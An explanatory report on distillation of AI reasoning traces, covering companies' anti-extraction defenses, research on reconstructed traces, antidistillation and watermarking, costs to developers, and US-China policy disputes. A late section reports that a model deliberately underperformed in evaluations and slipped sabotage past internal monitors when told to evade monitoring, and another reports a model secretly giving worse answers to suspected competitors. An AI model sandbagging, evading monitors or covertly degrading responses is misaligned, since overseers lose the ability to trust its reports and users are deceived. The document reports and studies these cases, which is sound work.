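Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since September 24, it has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's rate of mistaken blocks is below 0.1%. Charging for failed attempts means that a lower success rate raises the cost of each trace. At an invented price of 10 cents per attempt, a trace costs 44 cents when 22.9% of attempts succeed and about $11 when 0.9% do. If blocked requests were free, the distiller would pay only for successes, and the cost per trace would hardly change.

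Anthropic admits that its defenses require some developers to update their software, and that its classifier sometimes blocks legitimate requests, which customers still pay for. It also gave up significant revenue by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens. 许 reports that Anthropic sees this as a reason for companies to do nothing, since defenses are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

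A false-positive rate below 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 wrongful blocks per million legitimate requests. But OpenAI gives no such figure, which makes its own results harder to judge, because a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

### Why the two companies' figures aren't comparable

In percentage terms, OpenAI's success rates fell by 99.6% for earlier reasoning and 96% for current reasoning. It is tempting to set these beside Anthropic's 90 to 99% and conclude that OpenAI did slightly better, but the two companies measured different quantities. The amount of reasoning that distillers harvest, $H$, is roughly

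$$H = A \times p \times L$$

where $A$ is the number of attempts, $p$ the share that succeed, and $L$ the average number of reasoning tokens that a successful attempt yields. OpenAI measured $p$ in a test, with attackers that it had chosen. Anthropic estimated the change in $H$ among real distillers.

Either quantity can change without the other. If distillers responded to OpenAI's 25-fold reduction by sending ten times as many requests, they would still collect about 39% as much as before. If the success rate dropped to a fifth and half of the attempts went to other companies' models, the amount distillers collect from Anthropic's models would fall by 90%.

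Anthropic's figure is closer to what matters, since a student model learns from the text its developer obtains. But Anthropic can only count the extraction it recognizes. If some distillers switched to a method it hasn't discovered, measured extraction would fall even if actual extraction did not. OpenAI's test is less prone to this problem because OpenAI knew about every attack in it.

The range is also wide. If distillers used to collect a million traces in some period, a fall of 90% to 99% would leave them with between 10,000 and 100,000. The higher number is four times what Jahan and Sun needed for their small model. According to 日本時事新聞, the reported fall also covers only Anthropic's own platform, so it wouldn't include distillers who moved to a partner's service. Anthropic warns that distillers will turn to less protected models unless other developers adopt similar defenses, so some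 of the reasoning they no longer get from Claude may now come from another company's model.

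## Can a rival copy a model without its exact reasoning?

Hiding reasoning traces limits copying only if a rival does clearly worse with the text that remains visible. OpenAI's experiment suggests that a rival would, at least at large inference budgets. But Javaheri and colleagues had reported in September 2026 that student models gained as much from approximate traces, reconstructed from what current APIs openly provide, as from the full hidden ones. They told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the results before publishing them.

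Javaheri and colleagues also object to how researchers test defenses. The usual test trains a student on a defended model's outputs and measures its accuracy immediately afterwards. A company trying to build a competitive model would then train the student further with reinforcement learning. They say that all the earlier tests they know of, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, left out this step. OpenAI's experiment included a round of reinforcement learning, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

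### What reinforcement learning adds

Javaheri and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with distillation on eight base models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of mathematics problems. In the kind of reinforcement learning they used, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes its correct responses more likely and its incorrect ones less likely. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for seven of the eight models. Five models were small enough for the researchers to try both methods in sequence, and the combination worked best for all five. The table gives average accuracy.

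| Base model | Untrained | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |

Distillation helps because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts and gets eight attempts at it during training. The chance of at least one correct response is 0.8%, so the model will almost always learn nothing from that problem. If distillation first raises the success rate to 5%, the chance rises to 34%. The model would still do poorly in a test straight after distillation, failing 95% of the time, but it would now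 succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

The measurements fit this explanation. Distillation raised the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts more than reinforcement learning did, while reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single attempt more. *OPDSearch+* (2026) reports a similar effect on a different task, answering questions with a search engine. A 3-billion-parameter student trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning reached results that reinforcement learning alone could not.

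How much a rival gains this way depends heavily on the base model. Distillation raised final accuracy by 6 to 7 points for the Llama and Gemma models, but by only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the Qwen models. A rival starting from one of these Qwen models would have had little reason to distill another model, at least for this kind of mathematics.

### Approximate traces and exact ones

The researchers first compared approximate traces with exact ones using an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model whose full traces they could see. One copy of the student, Llama-3.2 3B, learned from the full traces, and another learned from traces that a small model had reconstructed from summaries. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning. Of the three tests, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the other two are harder.

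| What the student learned from before reinforcement learning | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Reconstructed traces | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

On the two harder tests, the students averaged 21.8% with reconstructed traces and 21.5% with full ones, compared with 16.1% for reinforcement learning alone. Immediately after distillation, students trained on full traces had scored higher, 13.1% to 10.4%, so measuring only at that point would have made the summaries look like a fairly good defense.

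The claim of equal gains holds only for the harder problems. On GSM8K, the student trained on reconstructed traces finished 12 points behind the one trained on full traces, and 4 points behind the one that had no teacher. Javaheri and colleagues reasonably focus on the harder tests, because a distiller would mainly want help with problems its own model can't solve. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, on harder problems, removed the deficit on GSM8K but opened a gap of about 2 points on the harder tests, in favor of full traces. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it could also grow with more training.

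The researchers then repeated the comparison with commercial models. After reinforcement learning, students trained on reconstructed traces from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well on the harder problems as students trained on the real traces. The researchers got the real traces through a partner's service that had not yet fixed a known vulnerability, an example of the weaker protection by partners that OpenAI has admitted. They had only reconstructed traces for Google's Gemini Flash 3.6 because Google had already blocked the extraction.

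The useful information came from the summaries. When the small reconstruction model wrote solutions without seeing any summaries, students gained nothing from those solutions on hard problems after reinforcement learning. The original summaries improved the student at first, but after reinforcement learning it was no better than a student that had never seen them.

### Why OpenAI's experiment came out differently

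That last result agrees with OpenAI's. In both experiments, a student trained on plain summaries did worse than one trained on full traces. OpenAI's published comparison didn't include a student trained on reconstructed traces, so it doesn't test the claim that worries Javaheri and colleagues most.

OpenAI's figures don't show how well its student would have done without a teacher, but their finding about plain summaries suggests an answer. If summaries added nothing lasting in OpenAI's experiment either, reinforcement learning alone would have achieved roughly the summary student's 26.2% on ExploitBench, and the trace student's whole 9.8-point advantage came from the traces. This would strengthen OpenAI's case for hiding traces from a naive copier, but the more skillful copier would remain unexamined.

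The length of the reasoning is probably the most important difference between the experiments. At the setting that Javaheri and colleagues mainly used, Claude's median trace was only 175 tokens long, about a paragraph, and a summary of a paragraph can keep nearly every step. They also limited their students to 2,048 tokens per answer in testing. OpenAI's trace student had its advantage at the largest budget, and on ExploitBench it scored lower than the summary student at about 16,000 weighted tokens. Weighted tokens aren't identical to tokens, but the mathematics tests were clearly at the short end, where OpenAI didn't find an advantage for traces either. A summary of an hour's work on software has to leave out far more, and a small model may be unable to fill in the gaps correctly.

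The results may also depend on the student model. The equal gains come from one base model, Llama-3.2 3B. Qwen2.5 students ended with the same result whether they had trained on full traces, reconstructed traces or nothing, and two other small models did too poorly to be informative. A frontier company's base model might reconstruct missing steps much better than a 3-billion-parameter model, which would help the copier. Its training might also already cover everything that a summary could add.

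The effect of the amount of reinforcement learning is harder to judge. O'Shei describes OpenAI's round as "lightweight", and a longer one might have closed the gap between its students. But the lightweight round widened the gap on ExploitBench and narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate.

### Learning from what an agent does

Longer tasks, unlike mathematics problems, also show a copier the actions a model takes along the way. When a model works as an agent, the developer's software has to carry out each action, such as opening a file, running a test or editing a line of code, so OpenAI can hide the reasoning behind the action but not the action itself.

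*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested how much a student can learn from these visible actions on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks in simulated apps, and SWE-bench Verified, where it repairs real software. With an open Qwen model of 27 billion parameters as the teacher, actions alone raised a 4-billion-parameter student's success on AppWorld from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, visible outputs and the API's own summaries raised the same student's success to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified.

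This is the strongest evidence that a rival can copy a good deal without exact traces, because it involves an OpenAI model and the kind of tasks customers pay for. The summaries were quite useful here, unlike the plain summaries in the mathematics experiments, perhaps because they came with a complete record of what the teacher did. But these figures don't show how much more the student would have improved with Luna's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's finding that traces add something could be correct even if most of the transfer happens without them.

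It's also unclear how far the result extends to larger students. A model that starts at 7% has plenty of room to improve, and a serious competitor's model would start much higher. The benefit didn't shrink in the one comparison of sizes, where actions alone raised a 32-billion-parameter student by 13 points, from 12% to 25%, and the small one by 11 points, but both students are weak by the standards of late 2026.

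Javaheri and colleagues conclude that no defense applied to single responses is likely to stop distillation if the responses remain informative. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of its steps, and so does a distiller. Among single-response defenses, they make an exception for blocking a whole dangerous subject. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused cybersecurity questions, which reportedly frustrated a rival that wanted to use it to improve its own model's cyber skills. OpenAI's experiment suggests a limit to this approach, since its student models learned from programming and defensive work and were then tested on exploitation. Javaheri and colleagues are more hopeful about defenses that look for patterns across many requests, as OpenAI's account-level detection does.

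### Making outputs worse to learn from

A company could also release its model's text but alter it so that models trained on it learn badly. US agencies have recommended altering responses to suspected distillers, but neither OpenAI's summary of its four layers of defense nor O'Shei's account of the document mentions altered outputs or watermarks.

Ma and colleagues state the aim formally. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the original teacher and $\mathcal{T}_R$ the same teacher with its responses rewritten by a procedure $R$. Let $S_{\text{clean}}$ be a student of the first and $S_R$ a student of the second. A good rewriting procedure satisfies

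$$\text{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}}) - \text{Acc}(S_R) > \delta$$

$$\text{Acc}(\mathcal{T}) - \text{Acc}(\mathcal{T}_R) \le \epsilon$$

where Acc is accuracy on a set of test questions, $\delta$ is large and $\epsilon$ is small. The student should therefore lose a lot of accuracy while the teacher loses almost none. Ma and colleagues add that the rewritten text should keep its meaning and quality, since otherwise a teacher could satisfy both conditions by surrounding correct answers with nonsense.

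Their best method used a second language model to rewrite each finished trace in dense technical language. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter had 120 billion. The table shows students' accuracy on GSM8K.

| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

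The reported reduction of up to 61.3% refers to the Qwen student, whose accuracy fell by 61.3 percentage points, from 74.9% to 13.6%. The student lost more than four fifths of its accuracy. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the much larger rewriter corrected some of its mistakes.

OpenAI couldn't count on that advantage, since a company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting. Two other tests in the paper are closer to its situation. When the teacher and rewriter both had 7 billion parameters, the Llama 3B student fell only to 30.2%. When both had 120 billion, it fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. The teacher lost less than a point in each case, so the method still met the formal aim, but by a smaller margin.

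The last column of the table raises a more serious doubt, because students of rewritten traces did only slightly better than students that saw no reasoning at all. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the rewritten GSM8K traces released by Ma's group, the median length had shrunk from 240 words to 2. The students may have learned little because there was almost no text left to learn from. On a different set of problems, an automated judge rated the text quality of the rewritten traces 3.83 out of 5, against 4.01 for the originals, so the method doesn't always destroy the explanation. But the headline figure comes from GSM8K, where a company could get much the same protection by withholding the traces, as OpenAI already does.

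OpenAI would have to apply such a method to the summaries, explanations and agent actions it still shows. Customers read the explanations and run the actions, so OpenAI has much less room to alter them.

### Students that adapt

The results above assume a student that learns equally from everything it receives. Allouah and colleagues treat distillation as a game in which the student responds to the defense. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the original teacher, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ the altered version that the company releases, and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ the mix of responses that the student actually learns from after deciding how much weight to give each one. If $v(x,y)$ is the value to the student of response $y$ to request $x$, the company and the student are playing for

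$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}} \; \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[v(x,y)\right]$$

The company wants this average value to be low, but $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ has to stay close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ or customers will notice. The student weights responses to raise the value, but $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ has to stay close to $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ because the student can only choose among responses it has received. Most earlier defenses faced a student that gives every response equal weight and so does nothing to raise the value.

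The researchers tested two defenses on GSM8K. Antidistillation sampling, from Savani and colleagues, changes how the teacher picks its tokens. The researchers' own method, which needs less computation, mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model. The adaptive student simply gave more weight to the more useful responses, without making extra requests.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student |
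|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| Mixture with a weaker model | 82% | 39% | 49% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points and the adaptive student's by only 5. Some protection remained, but the teacher also lost 5 points and took almost three times as long to produce its responses. A company seems unlikely to accept this for its paying customers. A real distiller could also do more than the adaptive student did, such as sending new requests or editing the text, so Allouah and colleagues describe the loss of protection they measured as a lower bound. *DistillGuard* (2026), which tested several defenses against naive copiers only, likewise describes its figures as upper bounds on the protection.

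Students can adapt partly because the damage is often easy to see. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling could make a model switch languages midway through reasoning about an English question. Hartman and colleagues respond by deleting only a few influential sentences from each trace, mostly ones in which the model plans or checks its work. They leave the calculations and the answer alone. This made distillation less effective for students from several model families, and the remaining text stayed readable.

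Simple attempts to undo some alterations have failed. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces made Ma's student models perform even worse, although so little text was left that there may have been nothing to recover. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which alters the style of traces, found that a stronger paraphrasing model didn't restore its student models' accuracy either.

A copier can also adapt by using reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues trained students on traces from antidistillation sampling at several strengths, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The percentages in the left column show how much of its accuracy the teacher lost.

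| Traces | Qwen 0.5B, after distillation | Qwen 0.5B, after reinforcement learning | Llama 3B, after distillation | Llama 3B, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.3% | – | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Altered (10%) | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Altered (30%) | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

The paper's main text presents the Qwen result, in which reinforcement learning erased the difference between altered and unaltered traces. But it also erased nearly all the benefit of distillation. A student trained on unaltered traces scored only 0.3 points higher than one with no teacher, so there was almost no gain for a defense to prevent.

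The Llama result, which is in the appendix, is more informative because distillation added 3.6 points there. The defense survived reinforcement learning, and students trained on the altered traces did worse than if they had never copied the teacher at all. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the method can sometimes work, but suggest that these students may just have had a worse teacher. A defender wouldn't care why the copy was bad. On this evidence, the stronger objection to antidistillation sampling is that the teacher loses a tenth of its accuracy, because the claim that reinforcement learning breaks the defense rests on a rather poor test.

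### Watermarks that a copy inherits

A watermark doesn't make copying harder. It puts a hidden pattern into a teacher's outputs that students pick up in training, so that the teacher's developer can later recognize a copy. Ma and colleagues require a test $V$ for a watermark $\mu$ to satisfy

$$\Pr[V(S_R, \mu) = 1] \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[V(S_{\text{clean}}, \mu) = 1] \le \epsilon$$

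where $V = 1$ means that the test finds the watermark. It should nearly always find it in students of the marked outputs, and almost never in other models. The watermark also shouldn't make the teacher or the student noticeably less accurate, or a copier would have a reason to look for it.

Their method inserts a meaningless equation, linking an arbitrary code to an arbitrary value, into 10% of the teacher's traces. The developer then gives a suspected copy the code and checks whether it responds with the value. With five queries, the test identified the three students in 100%, 98% and 55% of trials. With twenty, it identified each in at least 99%. It raised no false alarms with five queries, and with twenty it wrongly flagged only one model, in 2% of trials. An older method that replaces words with synonyms wrongly identified models as copies at least 76% of the time. Three attempts to remove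 the new watermark all left it detectable and made the students less accurate.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* found that students inherit little of a teacher's reaction to a hidden trigger when they learn from the teacher's text. This does not conflict with Ma's result, because in Ma's method the trigger and the response both appear in the training text, so the student sees the pair many times.

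A real case would be harder than these tests. The experiments covered students of a single teacher, while a large developer trains on text from many sources. If OpenAI's outputs made up 5% of a rival's training data and 10% of those outputs carried the mark, only 0.5% of the data would contain it. Accusing a company also requires a very low rate of false alarms, and zero false alarms in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Even a correct match wouldn't prove that the developer had distilled on purpose, because people post AI-written text online and other companies train on it.

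A meaningless equation used as a watermark would puzzle customers if it appeared in a visible answer, and it might reveal the watermark. Honest customers would never see it in hidden reasoning, but there it would identify only student models trained on extracted traces, not those that learned from answers, actions or summaries.

A watermark is probably most useful as evidence of who did the copying. OpenAI attributed part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot without publishing its technical evidence. If a model with public weights gave the right response to a secret code, anyone with the code could check. But revealing the code would also show the rival what to remove from its next version, so each watermark might support only one accusation. By then the rival would already have its copy, and if it had released the weights, anyone could have downloaded them.

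## What do the defenses cost developers and users?

OpenAI's defenses also affect customers who aren't trying to copy its models. Developers may have to rewrite software that edits old messages, because GPT-6.2's API discards the reasoning that came after an edit. A classifier may block an ordinary request by mistake. And customers who hand long tasks to an agent can't read the full reasoning behind what it does.

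### Software that edits its history

Developers summarize old messages, trim tool results and change settings for ordinary reasons, such as saving tokens. Anthropic's documentation for its similar rule lists other edits that invalidate later reasoning and are easier to overlook. Some programs add a reminder to a user's message and remove it later. Others save a session and rebuild it from templates the next day, which can accidentally change the text slightly.

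OpenAI recommends adding new material at the end of the history and leaving the rest unchanged. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains how to do this when changing how hard the model reasons, and its compaction guide covers new tools. The suggestions below for tool results and dates apply the general advice.

| Edit | Usual purpose | Alternative that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
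| Replace old messages with a summary | Stay within the model's length limit | Use OpenAI's compaction function |
| Shorten old tool results | Save tokens | Shorten each result before sending it the first time |
| Change how hard the model reasons | Spend less on easy steps | Append a settings update |
| Add a tool | Let the model do something new | Append an item that declares the tool |
| Update the date in the instructions | Keep the model informed | Put the new date in a new message |

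The alternatives aren't always as good. For example, a developer who shortens a test log in advance has to guess which lines the model will need.

When the model loses its reasoning, reconstructing it takes more tokens and time and costs more money, and the answers can get worse. The loss hardly matters in a short chat, and models before GPT-5.6 by default used only the reasoning from the current turn, meaning everything since the user's last message. An agent, however, may work for hours within one turn. The older models kept the reasoning from that turn, but GPT-6.2 loses it if the software edits something earlier in the conversation.

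### A coding agent before and after the change

Suppose an agent has spent an hour repairing a large program. Its history contains 20,000 tokens of instructions, 100,000 tokens of tool results and 30,000 tokens of reasoning. (All figures in this example are invented except the prices.) The agent's software now replaces 80,000 tokens of old test logs with short notes. Nearly all the reasoning came after the first of those logs.

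Under the old rule, the model keeps its earlier reasoning and needs only 1,000 tokens of new reasoning to choose its next step. Under the new rule, it has to reconstruct why it made its earlier changes, which takes 12,000 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, this increases the time from ten seconds to two minutes.

OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. 日本時事新聞 reports a 20% price cut for the top GPT-6.2 model, but the table uses the older prices throughout to isolate the effect of the rule. The table also includes a 90% discount on input that repeats the beginning of a recent request, the maximum mentioned in OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026). Editing the history ends this discount for everything after the edit.

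| Rule and software | Discounted input (tokens) | Full-price input (tokens) | New reasoning (tokens) | Cost of request | Reasoning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, shortens logs | 20,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | $0.57 | 10 seconds |
| New rule, shortens logs | 20,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | $0.82 | 2 minutes |
| New rule, leaves logs alone | 150,000 | 0 | 1,000 | $0.20 | 10 seconds |

The costs exclude small items such as the visible answer, and are based on the assumption that OpenAI charges for old reasoning as input only when the model can use it.

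Leaving the logs in place is cheapest for this one request. But each later request resends the history, which costs about 15 cents at the discounted price with the logs and 5 cents without them. So even under the new rule, shortening the logs once pays for itself after about seven requests. The loss of quality may matter more than the money, since the model might retry a repair it had already ruled out.

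Software that shortens part of the history before every request does much worse, because each edit also discards the reasoning that the model has just reconstructed. If each edit added 11,000 output tokens, 100 requests would take three more hours and cost $55 more. Developers who need to edit the history can reduce these losses by doing it rarely and in large batches.

### What compaction keeps

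Even software that never edits its history will eventually reach the model's length limit, and can then use OpenAI's compaction function. The developer sets a threshold, which is 200,000 tokens in OpenAI's example of a long coding task. When the conversation passes the threshold, OpenAI's server condenses it and adds an encrypted item that carries the important information and reasoning forward. Developers can also request compaction themselves, for instance between two stages of a job. Compaction works even for customers who don't let OpenAI store their data.

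If compaction reduced the coding agent's history from 150,000 tokens to 15,000, rereading it would cost about 1.5 cents per request instead of 15, not counting the cost of the compaction itself. The model would also keep at least the gist of its earlier reasoning.

However, developers can't read the encrypted item or choose what goes into it. A developer who writes the summary can make sure it includes the customer's instruction not to touch the payment system. With compaction, the developer has to trust OpenAI to preserve that instruction, or repeat it in a new message. Another company's model can't read the item either, so changing providers in the middle of a long task is harder.

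### Ordinary requests that a classifier blocks

OpenAI hasn't said how often its defenses against extraction block legitimate requests. But in the GPT-5.6 section of its developer guide, it warns that its classifiers for cyber and biological misuse, which are separate safeguards, "may occasionally intervene on legitimate work", and that a response can pause for several seconds while the classifiers review it.

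Even a low false-positive rate would affect many people. Suppose the rate is 0.1%, the upper limit that Anthropic gives for its own classifier, and OpenAI handles 100 million requests a day (an invented number). The classifiers would then block about 100,000 legitimate requests a day. If one request in 10,000 were an extraction attempt and the classifiers caught 90% of those, they would also block 9,000 extraction attempts. More than nine in ten of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

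Agents are especially likely to run into mistaken blocks, because a single task can involve hundreds of requests. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, a task with 200 requests has about an 18% chance of at least one mistaken block. At 0.01% per request, the chance is about 2%. The software can often retry after a block, but an unattended agent might stop and sit idle overnight.

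An average would also hide which users are mistakenly blocked most often. Someone who asks for recipes will probably never trigger a classifier designed to detect attempts to extract reasoning. If the classifiers mistakenly blocked 0.1% of all legitimate requests, and all of those were among the 1% that most resemble extraction, they would block one in ten requests in that group.

### Users who can't read the reasoning

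Hiding the reasoning also removes a way to supervise a model. O'Shei, who builds AI systems, objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. He argues that the chain of thought often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that without it a faulty process can run longer before anyone notices.

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old backups. In its reasoning, the agent notes that it can't tell which backups are old and decides to delete everything that nobody has opened this week. An employee who read this could stop the agent before it deleted anything. If the company sees only the deletions, it may find out too late to stop the agent.

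The complaint about payment is accurate. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a documentation page from before GPT-6.2, says that OpenAI bills reasoning tokens at the output rate and that one response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. In the page's example bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (86%) are reasoning tokens. The customer can see how many reasoning tokens were used but not their text.

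But OpenAI withheld raw reasoning long before November 2026, so its new defenses mostly block unauthorized access to text that honest customers already couldn't read. The objection applies mainly to the older policy. A change to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, more clearly took away something customers had.

Codex can divide a job among several agents, with a main agent giving instructions to the others. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June, developers have seen an unreadable string in place of these instructions. The change affected the GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models, but not Luna, the smallest. Someone filed a bug report on GitHub asking OpenAI to keep a readable copy on the developer's own computer. Some developers also complained that handovers failed because the other agents couldn't decrypt their instructions.

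The change may have nothing to do with distillation. OpenAI hasn't explained it, and The Decoder considers it just as plausible that the company wanted to pass information between requests without storing readable text on its servers. Hiding the main agent's instructions to other agents is arguably a bigger loss than hiding its reasoning, because those instructions are part of what it does. OpenAI's own guide offers developers a prompt for making such messages legible, on the grounds that a human may read them.

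### Do summaries and monitoring make up for it?

One reply to the objection is that users still get summaries. OpenAI provides them to developers who request them, although some may have to verify their organization first. A summary can show that an agent has misunderstood its task. But it could shorten the backup agent's reasoning to "identifying backups to remove", and the user has no trace to compare it with.

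A second reply is that OpenAI does the monitoring itself. According to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all of its internal use of the model, including the chain of thought. It also looks for signs of misaligned behavior in all external use that involves tools. This probably protects customers who would never have read a trace, and OpenAI can notice a problem that appears across many customers.

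OpenAI is less able to notice a mistake that depends on what one customer wants, such as deleting a database the customer meant to keep. According to OpenAI's guide, the monitoring is also asynchronous, meaning it doesn't hold up the model's work while it runs. An alert could arrive after the agent has deleted the backups. Developers can guard against this without seeing the reasoning, because their software has to carry out the agent's actions and can ask a person before any destructive one.

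The third reply is that written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of why a model acted, so users lose less than they might think. O'Shei concedes that such reasoning is not completely reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

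This reply also weakens the second one, since OpenAI's internal monitors rely partly on the same reasoning traces. The worst results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to hide something, and a model that is merely careless has no reason to conceal its plan. OpenAI says that keeping the chain of thought useful for monitoring is a core goal of its research. If the traces are useful to OpenAI for monitoring, they would presumably be useful to some customers too. The better argument for withholding them is that OpenAI can't show them to honest customers without also showing them to distillers.

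### Research that looks like extraction

Some legitimate research requires extracting traces from OpenAI's models, which the company's rules now explicitly forbid. Javaheri and colleagues, for example, needed real traces from commercial models, including one of OpenAI's, to compare with their reconstructed ones. If they repeated the extraction today, they would break OpenAI's rules, even though they weren't building a competitor. They could still run the experiment on open models, but they would learn less about OpenAI's.

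The ban on building substitutes is less clear for researchers. The small student model that Kopiczko and colleagues distilled from GPT-5.6 Luna completed less than half of its test tasks, so it is not much of a substitute for Luna. But researchers studying distillation have to make their student models as good as they can.

日本時事新聞's account of the new policies mentions advance review for resellers, but no exemption for researchers and no way to appeal. OpenAI could offer a similar review to researchers who want to test its defenses. An appeals process would matter most to small developers. A blocked request may delay them by a few minutes, but losing their only account could shut down their product, and they are less likely than a large customer to know anyone at OpenAI who can help.

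Small developers may also get into trouble because of their own users. If one user of a homework app tries to extract reasoning, the attempts come through the developer's account. OpenAI asks such apps to label each request with a stable identifier that distinguishes users without revealing who they are. This should let OpenAI act against one user without closing the app's account, although a dishonest developer could invent identifiers to make its own requests look like they come from many people.

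Anthropic's experience suggests that customers care whether a safeguard is visible. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that Claude Fable 5 originally gave deliberately worse responses to people Anthropic suspected of building competing models, without telling them. After complaints, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible and send suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company expected the change to cause more false alarms and gave no date for reducing them. Honest researchers may still be better off, because they can complain or use another model if they know a safeguard was triggered.

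## What does OpenAI ask of governments and other developers, and who disagrees?

OpenAI can close a distiller's accounts, but it needs governments to punish a company in Beijing or limit how many chips that company buys. 日本時事新聞 reports that, in the national security section of its November document, OpenAI supports a law that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities from American models. OpenAI also supports stronger export controls on chips. 新智元 called the document a declaration of war. That description seems rather strong, since the document mostly describes classifiers and account closures, but it is part of a political dispute that had been growing for almost two years.

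### The accusations before September 2026

The dispute began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled American ones at a fraction of the apparent cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train R1 (Urwin, 2026, *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*). The public evidence was weak. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. DeepSeek later denied the accusation in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on R1, writing that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model included text those models had written.

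On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Mahmood, who testified to the same committee in April, quotes the memo's claim that Chinese companies used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. The memo was more specific than Altman had been. Just Security reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek's employees of getting around its access restrictions by sending requests through third-party routers that disguised their origin. The news site Semafor adds that OpenAI told Congress it looks for, among other things, users who score the model's responses or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Outsiders still couldn't check these claims against OpenAI's records.

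The White House joined in on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, who heads its Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns. He warned that copying can remove the guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), whereas OpenAI's warnings about lost safeguards emphasize cyberattacks and pathogens. A day later, Just Security reports, the State Department told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

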